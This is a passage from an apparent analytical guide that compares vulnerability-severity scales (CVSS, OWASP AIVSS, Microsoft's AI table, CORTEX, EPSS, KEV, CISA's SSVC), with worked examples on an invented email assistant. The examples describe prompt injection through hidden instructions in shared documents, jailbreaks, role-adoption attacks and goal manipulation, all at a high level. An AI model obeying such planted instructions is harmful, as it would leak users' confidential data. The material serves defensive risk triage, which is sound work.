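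A matrix can also reveal disagreement. If the sales manager puts the leak in the bottom row and the security lead puts it in the top one, they will soon learn that the manager was thinking of a single email thread and the lead of every mailbox. This works only if they rate separately before they talk, because a single agreed or averaged rating hides the disagreement.

The defence is strongest when the risks differ by large factors, likelihood and consequence aren't negatively correlated, and the ratings are used only to choose which records to examine more closely. A wrong rating then wastes an hour of analysis, provided that someone also checks a sample of the low-rated records. The defence is much weaker when the rating determines how money is spent or whether a team may leave a flaw unfixed.

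A few changes improve a risk matrix while keeping most of its speed. The most useful is to give each band a numerical range, with the ranges growing geometrically. The company could use monthly probabilities of 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1, and losses of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000 and so on. It would then number the bands on each axis from 1 and add each scenario's two numbers. Adding works because each step on either axis multiplies the expected loss by ten. The five scenarios with equal expected losses in the first table of losses score 4 or 5.

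The possible errors now have known limits. A risk that scores at least two points more than another always has the larger expected loss. A risk that scores one point more may have the smaller expected loss, but by less than a factor of ten. Two risks with the same score can have expected losses that differ by a factor of almost 100. The company can rely on the scores when they differ by at least two points, and estimate the expected losses properly when a choice depends on a one-point gap or a tie. Narrower bands would tighten these limits, but only if the raters can tell the bands apart.

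The simplest way to fix priority numbers is to stop multiplying the ratings behind them. In 2019 the American and German automotive industry groups AIAG and VDA replaced the number in their joint handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. CERT/CC publishes a version of CVSS 4.0 as decision tables that give only the severity level, so readers have no decimal score to overinterpret.

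The company should record the metric values behind each CVSS score, since two people who both give a 7.5 may have disagreed about several metrics. It can write a page of rules for recurring questions, such as whether a clerk's approval counts as user interaction, and have a second person rate every tenth record without seeing the first rating. It still needs to consider the million-dollar leak separately, whatever its score.

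## Severity scales made for AI systems

CVSS has no metric for whether the flawed software can act on its own, retain information between sessions or use someone else's permissions. Those properties largely determine how much damage an AI agent can do once an attacker controls what it reads. Several scales made for AI try to account for them, in very different ways.

### AIVSS: raising a CVSS score for what an agent can do

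OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and adds to it according to the agent's capabilities. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). In OWASP's example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

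A rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The mail assistant might get these ratings:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without a person's approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1, because it reads and sends from every mailbox |
| Language | Plain-language text drives its actions | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
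| Non-determinism | Can act differently on the same input, with weak guards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5, because the logs are partial |
| Persistence | Keeps its memory from one session to the next | 0.5, because it remembers only the current conversation |
| Identity | Takes on other roles or permissions as it runs | 1, because it can send as any employee |
| Multi-agent | Works with many other agents | 0 |
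| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 |

The sum is 7. Suppose hidden instructions in a shared-folder document can make the assistant forward a confidential thread, and a rater gives this flaw a CVSS score of 6.0. (OWASP accepts only version 4.0 scores.) The uplift is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

uplift = (10 − 6.0) × (7 ÷ 10) × 0.97 = 2.7

The 0.97 is a threat multiplier, which is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. Adding the uplift gives 8.7. The rater then multiplies the total by a mitigation factor, which is 1 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. The final score is 8.7, 7.2 or 5.8, respectively. The thresholds are the same as in CVSS, so the first two scores are high and the last is medium.

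OWASP uses 0.97 as the default multiplier because attacks on agents are often written in plain language and need no compiling, and because AI tools can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. With this default, news that criminals have started using a demonstrated flaw can add at most 0.3 points, and here it adds 0.1.

### What the formula does to a ranking

If all ten factors are 1 and attackers are using an unmitigated flaw, the uplift raises its score to 10, whatever its CVSS score.

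Few agents would get a full point on every factor, but much of the same effect appears with the mail assistant. With a factor sum of 7 and the default multiplier, its unmitigated score is 6.79 + 0.321 × CVSS. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.0, which means no impact, would score 6.8, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 6.8 or more becomes critical. A difference of three CVSS points shrinks to about one. This reduces the effect of raters' disagreements about CVSS, but it also shrinks real differences between flaws by the same proportion.

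AIVSS ranks two flaws in the same order as CVSS when they have the same factor sum, multiplier and mitigation. This will happen often if raters treat the factors as properties of the agent, because all the flaws in one assistant share its permissions and memory. OWASP tells raters to score the factors separately for each vulnerability, and its examples give zero to factors irrelevant to the scenario. The AIVSS order can then differ from the CVSS order, but the difference depends on which factors each rater considers relevant.

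In OWASP's ten worked examples, amplification reverses the order of only one pair, although OWASP says it can significantly reshuffle the ranking. The score for a failure that cascades through several agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4, passing the score for an identity fraud, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both new scores are in the critical band, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so this change should not affect priorities.

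The examples do lose information, however:

| Severity band | Examples by CVSS | Examples by AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

A team that could deal with only three of the ten could use the CVSS bands to choose them, but not the AIVSS bands, which rate seven as equally urgent.

One of the seven is an agent that shuts down a city's water supply after malware feeds it false data. It scores 9.2, 0.3 more than an agent that leaks internal company data because an employee corrupted its document store. Like CVSS, the formula has no term for the number of people affected.

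Some of the example ratings are also hard to reconcile with the instructions. In one scenario, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. A factor sum of 6.5 raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 7.1, which is rated high. The sum includes a full point for self-modification. Under OWASP's rubric, an agent gets the full point only if it can alter its tools, control flow or code, and half a point if it can update only its prompts or configuration. With half a point, the score would be 6.7, which is rated medium. In the identity fraud example, the factors describe the attacker's deepfake system instead of the system under attack.

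#### The mitigation factor

A flaw with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7, so even one that criminals are using to take over whole systems would rank below the unmitigated assistant that gives inaccurate answers. That order may be right if the mitigation works. OWASP requires strong mitigations to be effective, validated and consistently enforceable but sets no success rate, so filters that stop 80% and 99% of attacks might both qualify.

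OWASP set the lowest value at 0.67 because it judged that no mitigation could remove all the risk that an agent's capabilities add. It calls the value provisional and plans to calibrate it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

Raters can also account for the same safeguard in two places in the formula. If the company requires a clerk's approval, one rater might reduce autonomy from 1 to 0, which lowers the score from 8.7 to 8.3. Another might leave the factors unchanged and count the approval as a strong mitigation, which gives 5.8. A third might do both and get 5.6. In the earlier estimate, approval cut the chance of a leak from about 2% a month to 0.1%, and none of the three scores reflects a reduction of that size. Raters also count an agent's reach (the systems it can affect) twice, first in the CVSS score and again under tools and multi-agent interactions.

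#### What is worth keeping

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal and that teams should not average them across findings. This is good advice, but the same objection applies to the formula, which adds ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the sum by a gap on an ordinal scale.

The factor ratings are more useful than the total. OWASP says that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, a team should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. The company did this with the mail assistant, and it could have reached the same conclusion by reading the table of factors without calculating anything. OWASP is also drafting decision trees to accompany the scores.

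### Microsoft's table of categories

Microsoft's security response centre rates the severity of flaws in the company's AI systems using a table instead of a formula. It looks up the type of flaw and its consequence, and the table gives one of four levels: critical, important, moderate or low.

| Type of flaw | What sets the level | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, or altered inputs that mislead a model, used to steal another user's data or act with their privileges | Whether the attack needs any user interaction | Critical if it doesn't, important if it does |
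| Copying a model or working out its design | How confidential the model is | Critical, important or low |
| Reconstructing training records, or inferring sensitive details in them | How confidential the training data is | Important, moderate or low |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data, or learning sensitive facts about the data as a whole | How confidential the training data is | Moderate or low |
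| Extracting what other users typed | How confidential the input is | Important or low |

If the mail assistant were a Microsoft product, Microsoft would rate a flaw that let an email make it forward someone else's thread as critical, because the victim does nothing. It would rate the flaw as important if somebody had to click "approve" first. CVSS raters disagreed about what counts as user interaction. Microsoft explains it in terms of clicks, which seems likely to cause fewer disagreements.

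Flaws that reveal information through the model's answers qualify only if an attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy, which Microsoft does not quantify. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, does not count as a vulnerability.

Microsoft handles harmful content separately. It lists eleven categories, including help with chemical or biological weapons, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and unequal treatment of demographic groups. Microsoft classes each issue as in or out of scope for investigation, without assigning a severity level. It considers how deep the model's response went, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the system. It describes this as an emerging area and expects its standards to change.

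Leaving out severity levels avoids false precision, but the classification then cannot help a company with one spare engineer decide whether to fix a chatbot that encourages self-harm or an assistant that leaks email. The company would have to decide based on its own objectives.

#### A table compared with a formula

Value judgements are easy to see in a table. Microsoft rates the theft of a highly confidential model as critical, but the reconstruction of highly confidential training records as only important. People whose medical histories were in those records might prefer the opposite order. They can point to the two rows they disagree with, whereas AIVSS would spread a similar judgement across a base score, ten factors and two multipliers.

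The table is also coarse. An injection attack that works nine times in ten falls in the same row as one that works one time in ten, although Microsoft's staff also consider ease of exploitation when they set the final level. The table does not distinguish a leak of one mailbox from a leak of ten thousand. It lists attacks that only influence a model's output, but does not distinguish a false price from a false diagnosis. It has no row for an assistant with too many permissions, though Microsoft reserves the right to classify whatever the table doesn't cover.

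Such a gap is at least noticeable, whereas a formula returns a number for any input, including 6.8 for a flaw with no impact. The table seems better for sorting incoming reports about a known range of products. A customer also needs to consider its own safeguards and how much a leak would harm it, and Microsoft's levels include neither.

### Aydin's score for reasoning flaws

Aydin's score covers seven ways to mislead a model's reasoning, such as burying the important facts under irrelevant text or prompting the model to adopt a role that overrides its restrictions. The score multiplies exploitability, impact and dependence on the model. Exploitability is the share of attacks that succeed, taken as the median across seven models. Impact measures how far a successful attack disrupts the task. Dependence on the model is the success rate at the 75th percentile of models divided by the median.

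Aydin sets impact to 1 for all seven flaws, so it doesn't affect the product. The median also cancels, because the formula multiplies it by the 75th percentile divided by the median. The product is therefore the 75th percentile of the attack success rate, which is the rate on one of the more susceptible models.

The last step rescales the products from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (product − lowest product) ÷ (highest product − lowest product)

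| Flaw | Median attack success | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload with irrelevant text | 93.3% | 0.999 | 10.00 |
| Emotional framing | 94.4% | 0.971 | 9.64 |
| False claims about sources | 55.9% | 0.633 | 5.21 |
| Identity confusion | 21.7% | 0.234 | 0.00 |

The other three flaws score 5.65, 8.91 and 9.33. Identity confusion scores zero only because it has the lowest product. If Aydin had left it out of the study, the flaw involving false claims about sources, which has a success rate of 55.9%, would have scored zero instead. If a developer halved the success rate of every attack on every model, all seven scores would stay the same.

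This makes the score unsuitable for deciding whether to deploy a system, one of the uses Aydin proposes. Aydin calculates residual risk by multiplying the score by the share of attacks that still succeed after mitigation. As illustrative thresholds, Aydin suggests standard deployment when residual risk is below 5 and further controls when it is above 9. But before mitigation, the worst flaw in any set scores 10 and the mildest scores 0, however safe or dangerous the system is. The mildest flaw therefore has zero residual risk even if the mitigation makes attacks succeed more often, as some mitigations did in these trials.

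The success rates are more informative than the scores, but they don't all measure the same thing. For invented citations, success means that the model gave an invalid identifier for a paper, and the rate excludes cases where it gave none. For false claims about sources, success means that the model adopted a planted error. A rate of 93% on one test and 56% on another therefore doesn't show which flaw would mislead more people in practice. Aydin also designed both the score and the experiments that supply its data, so an independent repetition would be more useful than a more precise score.

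### CORTEX

A fourth scale adds the legal and social setting of an AI system. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 groups of vulnerability from 0 to 1. They rate likelihood from 0 to 5 according to how often each group appears in the AI Incident Database, and they rate impact up to 5 for harms such as physical injury or leaked personal data. A curve converts the two ratings into a severity:

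U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)

The final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the social sensitivity of the use, G the level of regulation and oversight, T the technical exposure, E the reach of the deployment, and R the risk left after safeguards. For a general-purpose public chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues give these five terms values between 0.60 and 0.75. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U is 0.909. Severity adds 0.318 to its score and the other five terms add 0.438, for a total of 0.756, which they classify as high. With their default values for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the same flaw would score 0.881 and be critical.

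Adding the terms causes problems at both ends of the scale. The chatbot scores 0.438 before anyone considers a particular flaw, so even a flaw with zero likelihood is rated "low" rather than "minimal", which requires a score below 0.30. A chatbot flaw with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores 0.770, below the 0.85 required for "critical". For facial recognition in public surveillance, the five terms alone add up to 0.595, so a flaw that never happens there would outrank a chatbot's lack of monitoring, which scores 0.543. Multiplying the setting by the severity would avoid this, because a severity of zero would then give a score of zero.

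Muhammad and colleagues also intend combinations of high likelihood and high impact to escalate disproportionately, but the curve flattens towards the top. Increasing the product of likelihood and impact from 5 to 10 raises U by 0.25, while increasing it from 20 to 25 raises U by only 0.04.

Better oversight can also increase the score. An organisation that moves from documented AI procedures to externally audited ones gets a higher value for G, and its total goes up unless its residual risk falls by at least as much.

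The likelihood ratings depend on what people report, so they will tend to be too low for failures that companies can keep quiet. A model's gradual loss of accuracy gets a 2, and Huwyler suspected that companies seldom disclose this kind of failure. The counts for the 29 groups add up to 624, although Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to a group. Abuse of feedback loops gets a likelihood of zero despite three recorded incidents.

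### Whether the scores match real harm

Testing any of these scales would require scoring a set of flaws and then checking whether the high-scoring ones caused more harm. The evidence offered for the scales so far does not include such a test.

OWASP's ten examples are scenarios written to demonstrate the arithmetic, and OWASP is still asking organisations for data from real deployments. It ranked its ten core risks for agents by experts' assessments of severity. It also publishes a separate top ten for agentic applications in 2026, which it derived from the AIVSS risk categories. OWASP says this top ten is not an independent source of validation, so finding similar risks in both documents does not confirm them.

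Aydin measured how often attacks succeeded in a laboratory, which is evidence about one part of risk but not about how much harm the resulting errors would do. Microsoft presents its severity levels as triage guidelines and publishes no outcomes with them.

Muhammad and colleagues start with real incidents, which is a better starting point. But a score built from incident counts will resemble those counts, so a fair test would need incidents that happened later. They also ran simulations in which they varied the inputs slightly, by up to 10% for likelihood and impact. The score for discriminatory outcomes had a median of 0.769 and a 90th percentile of 0.783. This narrow range shows that small changes to the inputs make small changes to the score, but it would be just as narrow if the weights were wrong.

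Before adopting a scale, the company can run its own small test. Two people could separately score 20 records for which the company already has measured success rates and estimated losses, without seeing those figures. If most records end up in the top band, the scale can't help the team choose among them. If the two people often disagree about the band, or the scale ranks nuisances with small losses above leaks with large ones, the team should keep the individual ratings in its records but not use the total in its decisions.

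## Ranking with exploitation forecasts and decision trees

Nobody has yet checked whether the severity scales made for AI predict harm. Such a check is possible for software flaws with CVE numbers because attackers leave evidence of which flaws they use. Researchers have used that evidence to forecast exploitation, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has built decision trees that use it.

### Forecasting exploitation

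The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published CVE a probability. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* defines it as a daily estimate of the chance that someone will observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days. Each CVE also gets a percentile, which shows how its probability compares with those of other CVEs. A CVE can have a high percentile and a low probability because attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities.

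According to Hellsten and colleagues, the inputs include the text and metadata of the CVE entry, its references, signs that exploit code exists, and attacks recorded by intrusion-detection systems and honeypots (decoy machines). A machine-learning model learns which features were associated with past exploitation and uses them to score every CVE. It can learn only from attacks that sensors recorded, so it probably gives too little weight to quiet, targeted attacks.

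*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reported that version 4 drew on evidence of around 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version covers more than 318,000 CVEs, recognises published exploit code better, and gives probabilities closer to the observed rates. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data. Empirical Security develops the model and chose the measure, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

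An EPSS score of 0.30 means a 30% chance that someone will see the flaw exploited somewhere. The chance that attackers will use it against a particular company is usually much lower. The score also leaves out consequences. A flaw with a score of 0.30 that could cost the company $5,000 may deserve less attention than one with a score of 0.01 that could cost it $1,000,000.

### Flaws that attackers have already used

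CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws for which there is clear evidence of real attacks; published exploit code alone is not enough. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025), a flaw also needs a CVE number and clear instructions for dealing with it, usually by applying a patch.

The catalogue's entries are reliable, but it is far from complete. In August 2023 it had 984 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs, according to Hellsten and colleagues. The EPSS developers' figure of 12,000 exploited flaws a month is more than ten times the number of entries. Some of the gap must come from different standards of evidence, because a probe recorded by a honeypot is much weaker evidence of exploitation than a confirmed break-in.

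*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a metric, LEV, for estimating what such lists leave out. According to Greenbone, a security vendor, LEV combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into the probability that attackers have ever used it. For example, if a flaw scored 0.02 in each of twelve successive 30-day periods, and the periods are independent, the probability that it was exploited at least once is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

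Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of exploited flaws. If 1,000 flaws each have a 10% probability, about 100 of them are expected to have been exploited, so a catalogue that lists only 20 of them is probably missing most of the exploited ones. But any error in the EPSS scores carries over into this estimate, and NIST acknowledges that it needs industry's help to measure how well the metric performs.

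### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a priority list works. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that are on the list, and efficiency is the share of flaws on the list that attackers exploit. Suppose a company has 1,000 open CVEs and attackers will exploit 30 of them. If it fixes all 550 flaws with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more, and these include 27 of the 30, coverage is 90% and efficiency is about 5%. If it fixes only the 60 flaws with the highest EPSS scores, and these include 18 of the 30, coverage falls to 60% and efficiency rises to 30%. Which list is better depends on the cost of a fix and the cost of a missed flaw.

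Shimizu and Hashimoto tried to combine high coverage with high efficiency. Their method first selects flaws that are in KEV or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then treats as urgent only those with a CVSS score of at least 7.0. They tested it on 28,377 CVEs, using security vendors' reports of exploitation. Coverage was 85.6%, compared with 90% to 100% for lists based on CVSS alone, but efficiency was up to 18 times higher and the urgent workload fell by about 95%.

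That test used EPSS scores and KEV entries from the same date. If attackers had exploited a flaw before that date, its score may already have reflected the attack it was supposed to predict.

### A comparison with a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided this problem by reconstructing what a team could have known 30 days after each CVE appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). They removed flaws already in KEV, selected 5% of the rest by CVSS and, separately, 5% by EPSS, and counted how many of the selected flaws entered KEV in the next 180 days. They did this for CVEs published from 17 March to 31 December 2025 and again for the first quarter of 2026.

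| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| On the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40 later entries in 2025, so both scores did better than chance. EPSS did much better than CVSS. But more than half the entries were on neither list, and a team working through the EPSS list would have examined about 120 flaws for each one that later entered KEV. Doubling the EPSS list to 10% raised the number of later entries it included only from 16 to 20.

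The CVSS list for 2025 would have done worse than the EPSS list however its ties were broken. Most of the CVSS list came from 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8, six of which later entered KEV. Choosing the earliest published of the tied flaws captured two of those six. The 241 flaws with higher scores included another three later KEV entries, so even a list with all six would have had only nine, well short of the 16 on the EPSS list. EPSS had only seven flaws tied at its cut-off, and none of them entered KEV.

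The early 2026 result is much less reliable. The CVSS list had 589 places for 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8. These were filled in order of publication and ran out partway through the flaws published on 11 February, so the list included three of the four later entries in the tie and missed one published in March. Breaking the tie differently could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five later entries, so its lead of four to three means little.

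A flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores can change in opposite directions. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 0.035, which put it on both lists. By day 30, its EPSS score had risen to 0.638, but the method had switched to NVD's CVSS score of 8.8, which took the flaw off the CVSS list. CISA added it to KEV less than three months after publication.

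Waiting 30 days also has a drawback, because 92 of the 2025 flaws were already in KEV by then, more than twice the 40 that entered over the following six months. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the comparison at seven days, 70 were already in KEV and 60 entered later. EPSS selected 23 of the 60 and CVSS selected 14. A team that ranks its flaws once a month will therefore often learn of an attack before its forecast can help.

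KEV listing is an imperfect measure of success. Attackers may exploit a flaw that never enters the catalogue, and the catalogue records the date CISA listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. The 180-day window is also longer than the 30 days that EPSS forecasts cover. The study used only EPSS version 4, so it cannot show whether version 5 would have found more of the 21 flaws that both lists missed.

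### How far the systems disagree

The 5% lists for 2025 shared only 268 of 1,919 flaws. Other studies also find little agreement. For example, Tan and colleagues, as summarised by Hellsten and colleagues, found no clear correlation between severity and likelihood of exploitation across roughly 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records.

Koscinski and colleagues ranked 600 Microsoft flaws from April to July 2024 with CVSS, EPSS, CISA's decision tree and Microsoft's own exploitability index. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Four unrelated rankings would have shared about half a flaw in their top 100s on average, so the systems agree more than they would by chance, but not much. Three of them put too many flaws in their urgent categories, while EPSS put very few. Of the flaws that later entered KEV, only 19.9% had an EPSS score above 0.5 beforehand, and more than 22% had no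 score at all before exploitation.

Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, the decision tree and a proprietary score in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. The rankings again differed widely. EPSS scores for substation equipment tend to be very low because criminals can rarely make money from attacking it. A low score therefore doesn't mean low risk for an electricity company whose likely attacker is a foreign state.

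Much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the scores measure different things. Severity covers part of the consequences and EPSS covers part of the likelihood, so a team needs both. Using one number for both is an error, as in a rule to fix everything with a severity score above 7.0 within a month. Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the systems in a composite score, but that would again rely on weights that nobody has tested.

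### CISA's decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to assign each vulnerability an action instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, and CISA began adapting the tree to its own needs in 2020 (CISA, *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*). That work led to the first KEV entries in November 2021, as CISA (2022) explained when it released the tree to the public.

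The mail assistant's attachment bug can serve as an invented example. So far the company has treated it as a bug that crashes the assistant. Suppose a researcher now publishes code showing that the same malformed file lets its sender run commands in the component and take complete control of it. An analyst following the guide that CISA (2022) issued would answer five questions:

| Question | Possible answers | Attachment bug |
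|---|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited it? | None; public proof of concept; active | Public proof of concept |
| Can an attacker automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in? | No; yes | Yes, if ordinary mail filters let the file through |
| How much control does the attacker gain over the component? | Partial; total | Total |
| How much do essential functions depend on the component? | Minimal; support; essential | Support, because clerks could answer the mail |
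| What harm could people suffer? | Minimal; material; irreversible | Minimal |

The analyst combines the last two answers into one value, which here is medium. The tree then leads to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule and reassessing it if anything changes. "Track*" means the same schedule with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

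The recommended action for the attachment bug is Track*. If criminals start using the bug, the first answer changes to "active" and the action changes to Act. If the bug could only crash the assistant, its impact would be partial, and active exploitation would change the action from Track to Attend.

Anyone who disagrees with a result can trace it to a particular answer or branch, which is difficult with a CVSS score. The branches reflect some strong judgements. Four of the tree's 36 paths end in Act, the fastest response, and all four start with active exploitation, so the tree never recommends Act before somebody has been attacked, however dangerous the flaw is. The threshold for harm to people is also high. Financial harm counts as material only if it is likely to bankrupt several people, so one company's loss of a million dollars could still count as minimal.

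Two of CISA's rules would help with AI flaws. The first requires analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption instead of answering "unknown", which gives others something to challenge. Under the second, an attack that succeeds only by chance counts as partial if the attacker cannot reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. An injection that works one time in ten against an assistant that accepts unlimited mail would not qualify for this lower rating. CVSS has no comparable rule about repeated attempts.

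CISA's SSVC tree suits organisations that have to consider effects on others, and CISA recommends other trees for organisations with different missions. A company could reasonably replace the question about essential functions with one about its own objectives.

### Deadlines from four questions

In June 2026, CISA replaced two earlier directives with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets how quickly US federal agencies must fix flaws. One reason CISA (2026) gave is that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. The directive uses four yes-or-no questions, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. A system is "exposed" if strangers can reach it over a public network.

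| | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial control | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, total control | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders |

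The attachment bug is not in KEV, but an attacker can automate it and gain total control. Strangers can send the assistant mail, so the company should probably count it as exposed, which gives a deadline of three days. The 2022 tree rated the same bug Track*, which means fixing it on the usual schedule. The results differ because the directive includes exposure, which is not a separate question in the tree, and does not allow more time when a system is less than essential. The directive can therefore require a quick fix before the first known attack, which removes the main weakness of the older tree.

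However, if the company judges that an assistant behind a mail server is not exposed, the deadline becomes 60 days. The directive binds only federal agencies, but its effects will spread because FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December.

### How consistently raters answer

Little is known about whether two analysts would answer these questions alike. The CVSS survey found that raters disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings, but there seems to be no equivalent of similar size for SSVC. Coarse answers should help, since two people are more likely to agree on "partial" or "total" than on a decimal score. But when they disagree, a single answer can change the deadline from three days to 60.

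In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the records of 384 CVEs and asked for SSVC answers, using twelve styles of prompt and three imagined settings: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. They compared the answers with CISA's published ratings, but supplied the values for mission and well-being in each setting themselves because CISA doesn't publish them.

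Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 did best, scoring 0.79 for exploitation, 0.66 for automation, 0.65 for technical impact and 0.43 for mission and well-being, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the final actions was much lower. For the power plant, all four models scored between 0.06 and 0.10 for agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. Errors compound along a tree, so a rater who gets each of four answers right 80% of the time gets all four right only about 41% of the time.

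The models mostly erred by overstating urgency. Three of the four produced more false alarms than correct actions, which would recreate the overload that SSVC was meant to relieve. These were cheap models from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may well do better. A company that wants to use one could have it rate 50 flaws that its analysts have already rated, then count the disagreements about each answer and about the resulting action.

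### When public data thin out

All these tools depend on somebody describing each flaw, and that work has fallen behind. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE in the NVD, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. On 15 April, NIST (2026) reported that it had analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up.

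NIST now gives priority to flaws listed in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges (The Hacker News, 2026). Other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST has not scheduled them for analysis. NIST also no longer routinely gives a CVE its own severity score if the submitting organisation has supplied one. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into the unscheduled category, although users can request an analysis by email.

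These groups are a sensible choice for a national database but may not suit a small company. A flaw in a little-known AI library could matter greatly to a company that uses it, yet belong to none of the three groups. Prioritizing KEV entries also comes too late for anyone who hoped to use the analysis before an attack. David Lindner of Contrast Security, quoted in The Hacker News, advises defenders to concentrate on KEV and measures of exploitability. That is reasonable for a first pass, but the 2025 comparison found 21 vulnerabilities that were later added to KEV and that neither CVSS nor EPSS had ranked in its top 5%.

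Scores from other providers fill part of the gap. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data, 62.8% of CVEs had a CVSS score from someone other than the NVD, 19.6% had one from the NVD and 17.6% had none. Without the outside scores, the CVSS list contained one of the 40 later KEV entries instead of five, and none of the 11 in early 2026. Martinuz and Ceravolo recommend recording who assigned each score. Teams should also not treat a missing score as zero, because that would put unexamined flaws at the bottom of the list.

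On 5 October, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were public elsewhere but had no record in the CVE List, so any tool that reads only the list would miss them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) predicts that many flaws in the small applications people generate on demand with AI will never get a CVE number. A company whose staff generate their own mail scripts would have to check those scripts for flaws itself.

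### Flaws in a model's behaviour

EPSS covers AI software on the same terms as any other. A CVE in a library that runs language models gets a score, and it can enter KEV if attackers exploit it and a remedy exists. This system works well for the mail assistant's attachment bug but not for its jailbreak, which has no CVE number and so can have no EPSS score, KEV entry or LEV estimate. Even if KEV stopped requiring a CVE number, many injection flaws would still be hard to list because KEV also requires clear instructions for a remedy.

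An SSVC-style tree needs none of these, only questions that someone can answer. OWASP is drafting decision trees for AI agents, and a company could meanwhile write its own. For the mail assistant, three questions might be enough:

| Can harm happen before a person can stop it? | Can an outsider keep trying? | Has anyone seen it used? | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove the permission today | Hidden instructions, if the logs show attempts |
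| Yes | Yes | No | Restrict the permission this week | Hidden instructions, if the logs show none |
| Yes | No | Either | Restrict it at the next release | A false price planted in the shared folder |
| No | Either | Either | Keep the record open and retest each new model | An employee's jailbreak |

The actions concern permissions because there is seldom a patch to install. The tree also requires a response within a week, even if nobody has seen an attack. If CISA has reported no attacks on a numbered software flaw and thousands of sensors have detected none, that is some evidence that attackers are leaving it alone. Nobody collects comparable evidence about hidden instructions in one company's mail, so a lack of reported attacks there may only mean that nobody has looked.

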